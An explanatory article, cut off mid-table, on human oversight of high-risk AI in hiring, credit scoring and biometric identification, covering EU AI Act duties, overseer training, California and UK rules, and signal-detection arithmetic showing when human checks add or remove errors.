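# Human oversight of high-risk AI in hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, and the training it requires

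## What does it mean for a person to oversee a high-risk AI system?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person watches what an AI system produces and can step in when the output is wrong. It is becoming a legal duty in the European Union. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. It classes a limited set of uses as high-risk because they can harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and organisations that use AI in those ways will have to assign oversight to competent and trained people. The high-risk rules apply to hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification (recognising people by their faces or other bodily features) from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026.

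Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. A software firm that sells a CV-ranking tool is a provider, and the supermarket chain that hires with it is a deployer. A bank that builds its own credit model is both.

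Article 3 contains about seventy definitions, but none for the person who oversees the system. This person is usually called the overseer, someone the deployer assigns to monitor the system's output and, where needed, disregard it, override it or stop the system. An override is a decision by the overseer that departs from the output.

### Three cases

Suppose a company advertises a job and 200 people apply. A ranking tool reads each CV, compares it with the job description or with records of past hiring, and gives the applicant a score, a place in a ranking or a label such as "high fit". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a tool like this as an example. The recruiter sees the ranked list and can usually open the CVs. She can invite someone from further down the list, drop someone near the top, or add a person the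 tool missed.

If the recruiter opens only the top twenty of the 200 ranked CVs, she leaves 180 of the tool's outputs unchecked. Suppose the tool ranked a good applicant 140th because of a career break. The recruiter has the power to override that ranking, but she won't see it unless she has some reason to scroll down.

Suppose a woman applies for a mortgage. The system uses data such as her payment behaviour, credit history and income to produce a credit score, which may be a number, a ranking or a label. The underwriter, the bank employee who decides on the application, sees the score alongside the rest of her file, such as the application form, payslips and bank statements. Depending on how much discretion the bank allows, the underwriter can approve an applicant who falls below the bank's cut-off, refuse one who meets it, or ask for more documents. If the woman's score is low because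 of a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name, and a letter in the file proves it, overriding the score means approving her application.

Many lenders buy credit scores from a credit agency. In these cases, the European Commission treats the agency as the deployer and the lender as a third party that receives the result. The lender's underwriter may see the score but very little of the information used to produce it.

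In the last case, a street camera has recorded the face of the attacker in a stabbing. Police software turns the image into a template, a mathematical representation of the face, and compares it with the templates in a police database. The software then returns a candidate list, a ranked set of possible matches that may include scores, such as 8 out of 10 for Person A. The officer sees the camera image and the candidates' photographs, and can put forward the first candidate, a lower-ranked one or nobody.

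The option of choosing nobody is important because the attacker may never have been in the database, and a search set to return ten faces will return ten whether or not the attacker is among them. The European Commission describes a similar search after a terrorist incident, in which police must corroborate the ranked candidates with other evidence before identifying the person. The officer's choice is therefore an early step, and the later outcome, which may be an arrest, depends partly on it.

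An override is easy to recognise in the mortgage case, where the underwriter approves an application despite a score that indicates refusal. It is harder to recognise with a ranked list. A recruiter who invites candidates one to four and number seven has departed from the ranking, but perhaps only because number five had already found a job. A sensible test is to count a decision as an override only if it differs from the one the ranking alone would have produced and the person made it because she disagreed with the ranking.

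### Which systems count as high-risk

The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in its *Annex III*. In hiring, the list covers AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. In credit, it covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (human beings, not companies) or establish their credit score. In biometrics, the relevant entry is remote identification, which means establishing who someone is by comparing their bodily features with a database, without their active involvement.

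Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends for it. The European Commission states explicitly that adding a human check does not change the classification. The recruiter in the first case can ignore the ranking, but the tool is still high-risk because the ranking remains a primary input to her decision. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as converting CVs into one file format, but never for a system that profiles people. Profiling includes the automated evaluation of someone's work performance or economic situation, so a tool that ranks applicants or scores borrowers is unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

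The biometric entry excludes verification, a one-to-one comparison to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Examples include unlocking a phone with one's face and an airport gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport chip. However, the Commission would count the gate as remote identification if it also checked the traveller's face against a criminal database.

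The entry covers only remote identification. The Commission therefore excludes searches that use a photograph officers took of a suspect in custody, because the suspect takes an active part. An officer running such a search could face much the same candidate list as after the stabbing, with the same chance of picking the wrong man. The legal category is therefore an imperfect guide to where careful checking is worthwhile.

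The main exclusion in credit is fraud detection. A tool that spots forged payslips is not high-risk, even if its output later feeds into the credit assessment, as long as its main purpose is catching fraud. Systems that assess only companies are also excluded. The Commission would also exclude scoring for premium credit cards and holiday loans because it does not consider these essential services.

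Some of these boundaries could still change. The Commission published the guidelines on 19 May 2026 as a draft for consultation. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

### Approving, monitoring and hearing complaints

People use the phrase "human in the loop" both for a clerk who must approve every decision and for a manager who could in theory stop the system. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish these roles by what happens if the person does nothing. She is in the loop if no decision can go out without her, and on the loop if decisions go out by default and she can only prevent or change them. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

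A gate and a switch can look almost the same on a screen. Hiring software has a gate if it sends a rejection only after the recruiter approves it, however routine her approval has become, and a switch if it sends the rejection after ten minutes unless she objects.

The same person can hold both positions at once, for different decisions. If the ranking tool needs the recruiter's approval before it invites anyone, but automatically rejects everyone below a cut-off on Friday evening, she is a gate for the invitations and a switch for the rejections. The applicant in 140th place will be rejected unless she stops the system. Similarly, a bank might have an underwriter sign every mortgage, while small consumer loans go through automatically and a colleague watches the approval rate and can halt the system.

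When a lender buys credit scores from an agency, it is hard to say where the decision is made. Baum and Laux note that the Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. If the score is the decision, the underwriter cannot stop it, because the agency produces the score before she opens the file.

Monitoring also varies in timing, which determines whether it can help a particular applicant. If a bank holds back the day's refusals for review, the reviewer can still overturn one. If she reads the log a month later, she can have the cut-off changed for future applicants, but that doesn't help those the bank has already refused. Baum and Laux also include a person who sets limits in advance, such as a ceiling on the loans a system may approve alone, provided that she can revise the limits after seeing how the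 system behaves.

Someone who hears complaints does a different job, because she comes in only after the decision has taken effect, and only if the person affected objects. She can reverse that decision, but she sees the system's errors only in the cases that reach her. A rejected applicant who never learns that a tool ranked him 140th has little basis for a complaint. The European Commission also treats this stage separately. According to *Essential Services*, its web page of examples, software that manages complaints about loan decisions is not high-risk unless it reassesses creditworthiness.

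Baum and Laux call a person an overseer only if that person has had systematic preparation, monitors the system consciously and can intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but is not overseeing the system.

That standard is hard to meet in an ordinary workplace, where the recruiter, underwriter or officer who acts on the output may also be the only person around to question it. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but they argue that whoever has to keep the process moving has less distance from it. They suggest a second, independent reviewer who looks at patterns across many decisions, or a display that shows the operator where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how well either remedy works.

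### Two opposite ways to fail

A person with the right position and the power to act can still judge badly. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. Suppose a police officer looking for a stabbing suspect sees that the system scored its first candidate 8 out of 10. He puts the name forward, although a record on his desk shows that the man was in prison on the night of the stabbing.

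Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when following it would give better results. For example, an underwriter who remembers a borrower with an excellent score who stopped paying after three months might start refusing well-scored applicants whenever something in the file bothers her. Over the year, she would make more mistakes than if she had followed the score.

A person overseeing a high-risk AI system has to overturn its wrong outputs and leave the correct ones alone. Agreeing with the system is therefore not in itself a sign of automation bias, nor is disagreeing a sign of aversion. Anything that changes only the overseer's general readiness to override will improve performance on one of these tasks and worsen it on the other. For example, if a manager warns recruiters that a ranking tool is unreliable, they may correct more bad rankings but also reject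 more good ones. Praising the tool's accuracy could have the opposite effect.

Monitoring is also harder than it looks. Baum and Laux draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation tends to leave people with the more demanding part of a job while taking away the practice that kept them good at it. An underwriter who once decided every application and now sees only those the system cannot settle is in roughly that position.

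Long use of a system can also change the overseer's judgement. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that its predictions partly shape her idea of a dangerous case, even when she overrules it. Something similar could happen to a recruiter after two years of reading ranked lists. She may read a CV carefully but look for the same things the tool selects for, in which case her agreement with the tool adds little.

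For these reasons, the number of overrides alone tells us little about how well a person oversees the system. An underwriter who overrides one score in ten may be correcting the system's errors or adding her own, and her bank can't know which until it finds out whether the scores she rejected were wrong.

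## What does the law require of overseers, and why is a general AI course not enough?

The AI Act requires the provider to build a system that a person can oversee, and the deployer to find a suitable person and prepare them for the job. It sets these conditions for oversight but no target for how often the overseer should override the system.

### What the provider must build in

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, including through a suitable interface. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. For example, a provider that sells a ranking tool as a first sort of CVs can foresee that some recruiters will treat the top twenty as the shortlist.

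A provider can build an oversight measure into the system, specify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In CV-ranking software, a panel showing which parts of a CV lowered its score would be a built-in measure. An instruction to read a random sample of low-ranked CVs every week would be a measure for the employer. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A tool that sends out rejections by itself therefore needs stronger measures than one that sends them only after a recruiter approves.

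Article 14(4) lists what the system, as delivered, must enable the overseer to do:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
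- intervene in the system's operation, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

These abilities look different in each job. The mortgage underwriter can't interpret a score of 540 unless she knows whether it is a rank among applicants, an estimate of the chance of default or a point on the credit agency's own scale. The police officer needs to know that his software returns ten faces even when the attacker isn't in the database. The recruiter whose tool rejects everyone below a cut-off on Friday evening needs a way to stop it before it runs.

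Article 14's item on automation bias is weaker than the others. The provider has to enable the overseer to "remain aware" of it, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions, as in all three of these jobs. A provider might argue that a warning in the manual is enough, but a person can know about automation bias and still follow a wrong score. Article 14 also leaves out the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, although an underwriter who refuses good borrowers because she distrusts the score harms them too.

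The whole list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so providers can do less for a simple system. The law leaves a regulator or a court to decide how much less.

### What the deployer must provide

The central duty on deployers under Article 26(2) is to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Act does not define any of these four conditions.

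On a sensible reading, the underwriter in the mortgage case has the competence if she can read a credit file and see that the debt belongs to someone else with the same name. Her training is adequate if it has prepared her for this scoring system and the errors it makes. She has authority if she can approve the loan despite the score. She has support if she has enough time to read the letter that proves the mistake, access to the rest of the file and someone to ask when she is unsure. An underwriter with twenty years' experience may be competent but have no training on the model that the bank installed last month.

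Recitals are the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, and they guide its interpretation without creating duties of their own. Under Recital 91, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, overseers should be competent for their tasks, with "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy, training and authority". Training and authority could be parts of competence or separate conditions, but on either reading AI literacy is one part of what an overseer needs. The recital does not mention support, which appears only in the article.

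Other parts of Article 26 add to the overseer's work. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could create a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The overseer will often be the first to notice a problem, so she needs to know whom to tell. The deployer must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. A bank that complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law is treated as having met the monitoring duty, but Article 26(2) still requires it to have competent and trained overseers.

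An employer still has these duties even when a recruiter makes the final decision. According to the summary of the Commission's draft guidelines in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), there is no human-in-the-loop exemption.

An employer can also take on the provider's duties without meaning to. Under the European Commission's draft, this happens when an organisation changes the purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. Data Protection Report gives the example of creating an AI agent to sift CVs. A human resources department that builds such an agent on a general chatbot would have to meet Article 14 as well as Article 26. It would have to design the means of oversight itself, because the chatbot's maker probably did not design it for recruiters.

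The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. In July 2026, legislators reduced the maximum to the lower of the two figures for "small mid-caps", firms that are still fairly small but have outgrown the EU's definition of small and medium-sized enterprises. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would face a maximum of €3 million instead of €15 million.

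### Two people for a biometric identification

For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) also prohibits a deployer from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule exists because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified, according to the recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya.

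The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. So whether the officer in the stabbing case needs a second person to confirm his choice depends on the country he works in.

Even without a second checker, he would face other limits. Under Article 26(10), police who search recorded images for a particular suspect or convicted offender need authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They must request it in advance or within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence, which seems to fit the stabbing. But police may not make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the software's output. That presumably rules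 out arresting a man only because he came first on the candidate list. The force must also record each search in the police file.

Article 14(5) does not explain what "separately" means. If the second officer can see which face his colleague chose, he may simply agree, and it is doubtful that this counts as separate verification. A force that wants two independent checks should hide the first officer's answer until the second has given his own.

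### A softer literacy duty and a later overseer duty

Many organisations know the AI Act's training rules through Article 4, on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025. Article 4 covers every AI system, including a chatbot used to translate emails. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

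In July 2026 the EU replaced this article through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table compares the original wording (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*), the new wording (in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) and the overseer duty.

| | Article 4 as adopted in 2024 | Article 4 since July 2026 | Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Deployers of high-risk AI systems |
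| Who benefits from it | Staff and others who operate or use AI for the organisation | Staff and others who operate or use AI for the organisation | The people assigned to oversight |
| What the organisation must do | Take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" | Take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
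| Level each person must reach | "Sufficient", with no definition | No guaranteed level | Whatever the oversight task makes necessary |
| When it applies | 2 February 2025 to 26 July 2026 | From 27 July 2026 | From 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification |

The old Article 4 required, with some qualification, that staff end up with enough AI literacy. The new one requires effort towards that, and explicitly does not require organisations to guarantee any individual's level. An employer that offers a reasonable course therefore has a good case that it has complied, even if some employees learn little from it.

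Public authorities never enforced the old wording of Article 4, because the new wording replaced it on 27 July 2026, before supervision was due to begin at the start of August.

Article 26(2) has not been softened in the same way. The people a deployer assigns to oversight must still have what the task requires. A bank that runs an excellent training programme but puts an unprepared underwriter in charge of the scoring system still breaches the article. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which copies the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, gives the duty in its original wording. The law firm William Fry also concluded that the delay did not materially change the substance of the high-risk rules.

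The amending regulation did change the date from which the rules for the uses in Annex III apply, moving it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Some news reports still give the old date, but the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, gives the new one. Legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that going ahead anyway would have made compliance much more expensive. When they changed Article 4, by contrast, they objected to the burden of the duty itself.

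The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new date, until their design changes significantly. According to the regulation's recitals, this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling identical ones. On this reading, an employer could buy an unchanged ranking tool in 2028 and would have no duty to its overseers under Article 26(2).

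How much the exception matters will depend on how often providers redesign their products and on what counts as a significant change, which the regulation does not define. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems have not changed. A police force therefore has a final deadline for its old face recognition software, but a private employer may not have one for an old ranking tool.

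Other laws apply before December 2027, so an employer should not assume that it can neglect oversight until then. The law firm DLA Piper argues that the AI Act and data protection law increasingly create the same practical expectations for human intervention, and it recommends that organisations record and analyse overrides. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), member states can also keep or introduce rules that protect workers better when employers use AI.

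### Where a general course falls short

Suppose a supermarket chain buys a three-hour online course for all its office staff. The course explains what machine learning is, describes some systems that discriminated, warns against trusting AI blindly and ends with a quiz. For an office worker who uses a chatbot to draft letters, this could meet much of what the new Article 4 requires. The recruiter who oversees the CV-ranking tool takes the same course and gets full marks on the quiz.

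On Monday she opens the ranked list of 200 applicants. She knows that AI can be biased, but not that this tool marks people down for career breaks. She doesn't know whether "high fit" means that an applicant meets the job description or resembles people the company hired before. No one has shown her how to bring back the applicant ranked 140th after the tool rejects him, or how to turn off automatic rejections. Of the abilities listed in Article 14(4), the course has properly covered only awareness of automation bias, and the others depend on the system she is using.

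System-specific training could fill those gaps, but it would meet only one of the four conditions in Article 26(2), and it can't give the recruiter more time or authority. If she has forty minutes for all 200 applications, she won't read many of the low-ranked CVs, however well she understands the tool. If she needs a manager's signature to depart from the ranking but not to follow it, she has less authority than her job description suggests.

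A lawyer for the supermarket could make a serious argument that a general course may be all the training that is necessary. Article 14(4) requires providers to deliver a system that enables overseers to do certain things, but it does not require deployers to train anyone to do them. Article 26(2) only mentions "necessary" training, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities when they implement oversight measures.

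The Act contains no explicit syllabus for overseers, but recital 91 gives the purpose that determines what training is necessary. Overseers should be able to carry out the instructions for use and the human oversight "as set out in this Regulation", and Article 14 sets out that oversight. It would also make little sense to require the provider to build a stop function while letting the deployer assign someone who has never learned where it is. The better reading is that the deployer must ensure the overseer can exercise the oversight that the provider has made possible.

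The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, supports this. The Commission's AI Office was asked whether employees who work with a human in the loop comply if the company trains them internally. It answered that both the employees and the human in the loop need skills "targeted as to the system they are using". The AI Office would normally treat someone with a degree in AI development as AI literate, but it still tells employers to consider whether that person knows the organisation's own systems and their risks.

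In the same document, the AI Office addresses whether giving staff the instructions for use is enough training. For Article 4, it considers that relying on the instructions "might be ineffective and insufficient" in many cases. Article 26 requires deployers to make sure that staff are trained well enough to handle the system and ensure human oversight, and for this the AI Office concludes that relying on the instructions is not sufficient and further measures are necessary.

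These answers are guidance, which courts need not follow, and the AI Office wrote them for an earlier version of Article 4. But its comment on Article 26 does not depend on the old wording, so it remains the Commission's clearest statement about overseers' training.

Whether a course counts towards the overseer duty depends on its content, not its title. If the supermarket's "AI literacy course" included two hours of practice with its own ranking tool, using past applications and known errors, that part would count. A certificate in "human oversight" from a course that didn't cover the tool would count for little. The law requires only what is necessary, so a general course and a short demonstration might be enough for an experienced recruiter overseeing a very simple system.

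### The case for leaving the format open

The EU did not prescribe a course. When it rewrote Article 4, it argued that strict literacy duties did not suit every kind of organisation and added to the burden on smaller firms in particular. A compulsory forty-hour course would be far too much for a company of fifteen people that uses a ranking tool twice a year, and possibly too little for some staff at a bank where a thousand underwriters see credit scores every day.

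Germany's regulator agrees. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, Article 4 requires no standard format, external certificate or AI officer, and authorities do not routinely check training measures in advance. It suggests building up staff knowledge in stages, starting with the basics of data and AI, then covering the technology and risks of the systems their organisation uses, and finishing with training for their particular role. It also lists free help, including a network of about 100 AI instructors who support small and medium-sized German firms.

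A fixed format would also encourage organisations to buy only what the rules name. If the law required a certificate, many would buy that and provide no other training. An open format at least lets a police force spend its training hours on difficult face comparisons instead of the history of neural networks.

This flexibility can make it hard for organisations to tell whether they have done enough. The AI Office states that Article 4 does not oblige them to measure employees' knowledge, which is reasonable because the duty now guarantees nobody a particular level of knowledge. Applying the same approach to Article 26(2) would be a mistake. The Act lets deployers choose their method, but the overseers they assign must have the necessary competence, and a deployer that has never checked what its overseers can do will struggle to show that they have it.

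Keeping training records is sensible under both articles. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. It recommends documenting the content and length of training and who took part. The AI Office says penalties are more likely if there is proof that poor training or guidance caused an incident. Someone who suffers harm may also be able to sue under national law, although the AI Act creates no right to compensation.

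More detailed guidance is coming slowly. The Commission's draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk. Jones Day expects the national authorities that enforce the Act to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. As of early December, the final version does not appear to be out.

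Guidelines on deployers' duties would be more useful to anyone who has to train overseers. The Commission has promised guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers, and the July amendments explicitly added Article 26 to the subjects they must cover. These guidelines do not appear to be out yet either, and the amendments set no deadline.

Technical standards are also late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has requested and published in the Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the rules that standard covers. The European Parliament's research service reports that only one such standard on high-risk AI had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns providers' quality management. Some national authorities have published their own guidance. For example, the *Human Oversight Guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, goes through Article 14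 paragraph by paragraph and has a separate part on biometric identification. An organisation that waits for complete official guidance before it trains anyone could have very little time left before December 2027.

### Human involvement in California and the United Kingdom

In the EU, a high-risk system stays high-risk however carefully a person checks it, but in California and the United Kingdom, real human involvement exempts a decision from the special rules on automated decisions. This gives companies a reason to add a person who does very little, so the definition of involvement must be strict enough to rule this out.

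California's definition of human involvement is the more detailed of the two. It is part of the state privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring and lending, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A recruiter who reads only the top twenty CVs might meet this test for those twenty applicants, but not for the applicant ranked 140th, whose CV she never opened.

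The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions came into force in February 2026, is much vaguer. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. An underwriter who approves every recommendation within seconds would probably not count as meaningfully involved, but the Act doesn't list the conditions she would have to meet.

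Neither definition mentions training. California's comes closer to requiring it, because a reviewer who must know how to interpret a credit score will usually need training.

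## When does a human check reduce errors, and when does it add them?

A capable person with the power to change a system's decisions often improves them, but if the system is already fairly accurate, she can easily introduce more errors than she corrects. The rules in the EU, California and the United Kingdom are all based on the assumption that such a person will make decisions better.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

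Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer can do this only if she meets four conditions:

- causal power: she can change the system or its effects;
- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including which action would help;
- self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out;
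- fitting intentions: she wants to do the job properly.

Suppose the underwriter in the mortgage case notices that the debt belongs to someone else and enters "approve", but the bank's software ignores her entry and sends the refusal anyway. She lacks causal power over the decision. Sterz and colleagues call an option like hers a pseudo-option, and their examples include stop buttons that don't work.

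If a reviewer can override the software but the letter proving the mistake is missing from the file, she lacks epistemic access. People often don't notice this gap. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some tasks than on others.

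Self-control here includes the ability to pay attention as well as discipline. An overseer lacks it if she is badly short of sleep or if the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. An underwriter who has just read 300 files with correct scores may look at the letter without taking it in.

An overseer with bad intentions can add errors, as when a racist who oversees university admissions overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Ordinary incentives are probably a more common problem. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must invite only the best candidates and also prevent unfairness. These duties conflict if she can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people who look weaker on paper. Having to report every override could also discourage her from correcting a wrong output if she doubts that she can justify the change.

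Competence matters only as a way of meeting the conditions on the list, so it is not listed separately. On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible. An underwriter whose approvals the software ignores is therefore not to blame for the wrong refusals, even if she officially oversees them.

The conditions are deliberately vague about how much power or knowledge is enough, since that depends on the job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks them down into more practical questions. To monitor a system, the overseer needs the relevant information to be available, and she must notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she must be able to act, and a suitable action must be feasible at the time. These distinctions are useful because each problem has a different remedy. A bank can add a missing letter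 to the file, move one from page 40 to page 1, or teach the underwriter to read one she has misunderstood.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight among several people. In their hiring example, an AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower an applicant's score. A hiring manager sees a warning about transcription errors in each interview and can ignore the score. A technician compares scores across groups over time and can stop the scoring. A compliance officer decides whether the problems the others report amount to unfairness.

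The technician is there because the manager sees one interview at a time and would struggle to notice that a whole group was scoring too low. But when the researchers documented the hiring case, they found that having two designated overseers could make it unclear who was responsible, so each might leave a problem to the other.

They judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An overseer could meet every condition on paper without reducing either.

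### The overseer as a detector of wrong outputs

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose treating oversight as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory describes how people make decisions from uncertain evidence, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. An overseer has to decide whether the system's output is wrong.

A reviewer's hit rate, H, is the share of the system's wrong outputs that she overrides. Her false override rate, F, is the share of its correct outputs that she overrides. An underwriter who overrides 60 of 100 wrong credit scores and 10 of 100 correct ones has an H of 60% and an F of 10%.

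Signal detection theory assumes that every output gives a reviewer some amount of doubt. Wrong outputs cause more doubt on average, but a correct score can look odd because the applicant has an unusual job, and a wrong one can look ordinary. The reviewer's criterion is the amount of doubt she needs before she overrides an output. If she lowers it, she catches more wrong outputs but also overturns more correct ones.

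Her sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), measures how well she separates wrong outputs from correct ones, wherever she sets her criterion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. An underwriter who overrides 84% of wrong scores and 16% of correct ones therefore has a d′ of about 2. If she overrides half of each, her d′ is 0, which means she is not distinguishing wrong scores from correct ones. The usual measure of the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is positive for someone who is reluctant to override. Both formulas assume that doubt follows bell curves of equal width for wrong and correct outputs, which is only an approximation.

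These rates determine whether the check is worthwhile. Suppose a system makes N yes-or-no recommendations and a share p of them are wrong. Without a check, there are Np errors. With one, the errors that remain are the wrong outputs the overseer misses, Np(1 − H), plus the correct outputs she overturns, N(1 − p)F. The total falls only if the errors she removes outnumber those she adds:

pH > (1 − p)F

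Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

H/F > (1 − p)/p

This counts every error equally. If missing a wrong output costs M and overturning a correct one costs K, the condition becomes:

H/F > [(1 − p)/p] × (K/M)

The more harmful a missed error is, the lower the threshold. For a police force, putting forward an innocent person may be much worse than losing a correct lead, so it can accept more false overrides. A bank would need to calculate the threshold separately for approvals and refusals, because wrongly refusing a borrower and wrongly lending to one cause different harms to different people.

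The condition is stricter when there are more than two possible answers, because an override can replace one wrong answer with another. The officer in the stabbing case might rightly reject the first candidate and then choose the fourth, who is also the wrong man.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a wrong output. This is fairly simple when a credit score includes another person's debt. But Langer and colleagues point out that an organisation must choose a standard of fairness before it can identify unfair outputs. Two employers could calculate different hit rates for the same recruiter if only one considers it unfair to mark applicants down for a career break.

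### A good-looking check that doubles the errors

Suppose a bank's system recommends approval or refusal in 10,000 cases and is wrong in 5% of them. Without a check, the bank makes 500 wrong decisions. An underwriter reduces that total only if her hit rate (the share of wrong recommendations she corrects) is more than 19 times her false override rate (the share of correct recommendations she overturns). The threshold is 19 because the system makes 9,500 correct recommendations and 500 wrong ones.

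An underwriter can seem quite good at spotting errors and still add more than she removes. With an H of 60% and an F of 10%, her d′ is about 1.53. She catches 300 of the 500 errors but also overturns 950 of the 9,500 correct recommendations. With the 200 errors she missed, the bank now has 1,150 wrong decisions, more than twice as many as the system would have made alone.

If she then becomes more reluctant to override and her F falls to 1%, but she is no better at telling wrong scores from correct ones, her d′ stays the same and her H drops to about 21%. Over 10,000 files, she catches about 107 errors and adds 95. That leaves the bank with about 488 errors, 12 fewer than it would have had without her.

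Further adjustment wouldn't help much. At this d′, with the best possible criterion, she would override about 0.4% of correct outputs and leave about 472 errors.

A more perceptive underwriter, with a d′ of 2.5 and the same F of 1%, would catch about 57% of the errors, and the total would fall to about 310.

Urging staff to be more vigilant mostly shifts their criterion for overriding the system. If the cautious underwriter responds by overriding 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones, she catches 300 errors instead of 107, but the bank's wrong decisions rise from 488 to 1,150. The bank may mistake this for an improvement, especially if it records only the errors she catches. Useful training has to raise d′, her ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, for example by teaching her what this system's mistakes look like.

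Moving the criterion can still be right if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Suppose a missed error is five times as harmful as a false override. The threshold then falls from 19 to 3.8, and the underwriter who overrides freely now reduces total harm. If each false override counts as one unit of harm, the bank suffers 2,500 units with no check, about 2,060 with the cautious underwriter and about 1,950 with the freer one. The underwriter with a d′ of 2.5 reduces the harm to about 1,170, so sensitivity still matters more than the criterion.

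### Why better systems are harder to check

When a system is more accurate, the overseer has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs they could wrongly change. The table shows how many decisions in 10,000 cases are wrong under the same three ways of checking, at different error rates.

| System's error rate | Threshold for H/F | No check | H = 60%, F = 10% (d′ = 1.53) | H = 21%, F = 1% (d′ = 1.53) | H = 57%, F = 1% (d′ = 2.5) |
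|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,651 | 942 |
| 5% | 19 | 500 | 1,150 | 488 | 310 |
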